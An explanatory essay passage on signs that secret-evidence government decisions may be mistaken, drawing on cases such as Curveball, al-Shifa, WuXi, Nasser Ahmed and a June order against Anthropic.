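| The government refuses any summary | Knauff learned almost nothing for over two years | Any summary would expose the source |

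Nobody has counted how often these signs appear in files that turn out to be right, so a reviewer cannot use them to calculate the probability that a file is wrong. The FBI, for example, concealed how it had found Coplon even though she was guilty. The signs are more useful for deciding what to ask next.

Curveball's story looked well supported until investigators traced each report to its source. If the reasons for an order have changed, the reviewer should also ask what new evidence arrived and when. Democracy Now!'s *Empta* lists three official explanations for the al-Shifa attack: a link to bin Laden, the trace of EMPTA, and weapons production for Iraq. All three could have been true, but an agency that replaces a reason when critics attack it may be defending a decision it has already made.

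A reviewer can easily check whether the written reasons for a decision came after it. In October 2025, a deputy secretary told Congress that WuXi belonged on the list, a month before officials met the company to hear its side. The Pentagon posted its one-sentence accusation against WuXi in February 2026, withdrew it about an hour later, and published the same sentence in June. Its internal report was dated May 29. The Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic, which reflected a mistaken belief about remote access to Claude, also came after the public announcement. In both cases, the reviewer should ask for whatever the official had read when the decision was made.

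Officials' behaviour can show how worried they were. In Ibrahim's case, they let a supposed terrorist suspect board a plane the day after police arrested her. With an AI model, the reviewer could ask whether government staff still use it, how long officials waited before acting, and whether they warned other countries. Staff may be using the model under stricter controls, but officials should be able to describe those controls.

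The most serious sign of a mistake is the government's refusal to answer questions even from someone with a security clearance, because the risk of revealing secrets to the accused cannot explain that refusal. Nasser Ahmed, an Egyptian seeking asylum in New York, was detained for more than three years on secret evidence. His immigration judge had a security clearance and asked to question the FBI's sources in private. According to the ACLU's *Disclosure of Classified Opinion in Immigrant Deportation Case*, the government would not produce the sources, discuss their reliability or explain Egypt's part in gathering the evidence. Egypt had its own reasons to want Ahmed silenced. An FBI agent also argued that Ahmed should stay in jail because detention had made him more influential, reasoning that would strengthen the case for holding him the longer he was held.

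The June order against Anthropic showed at least two of the signs. Officials publicly gave a different reason from the one in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, and the letter did not summarize the evidence. These signs do not prove that the order was a mistake, but a reviewer that evening would have had good reason to ask Lutnick for the assessment behind his letter and the date of that assessment.
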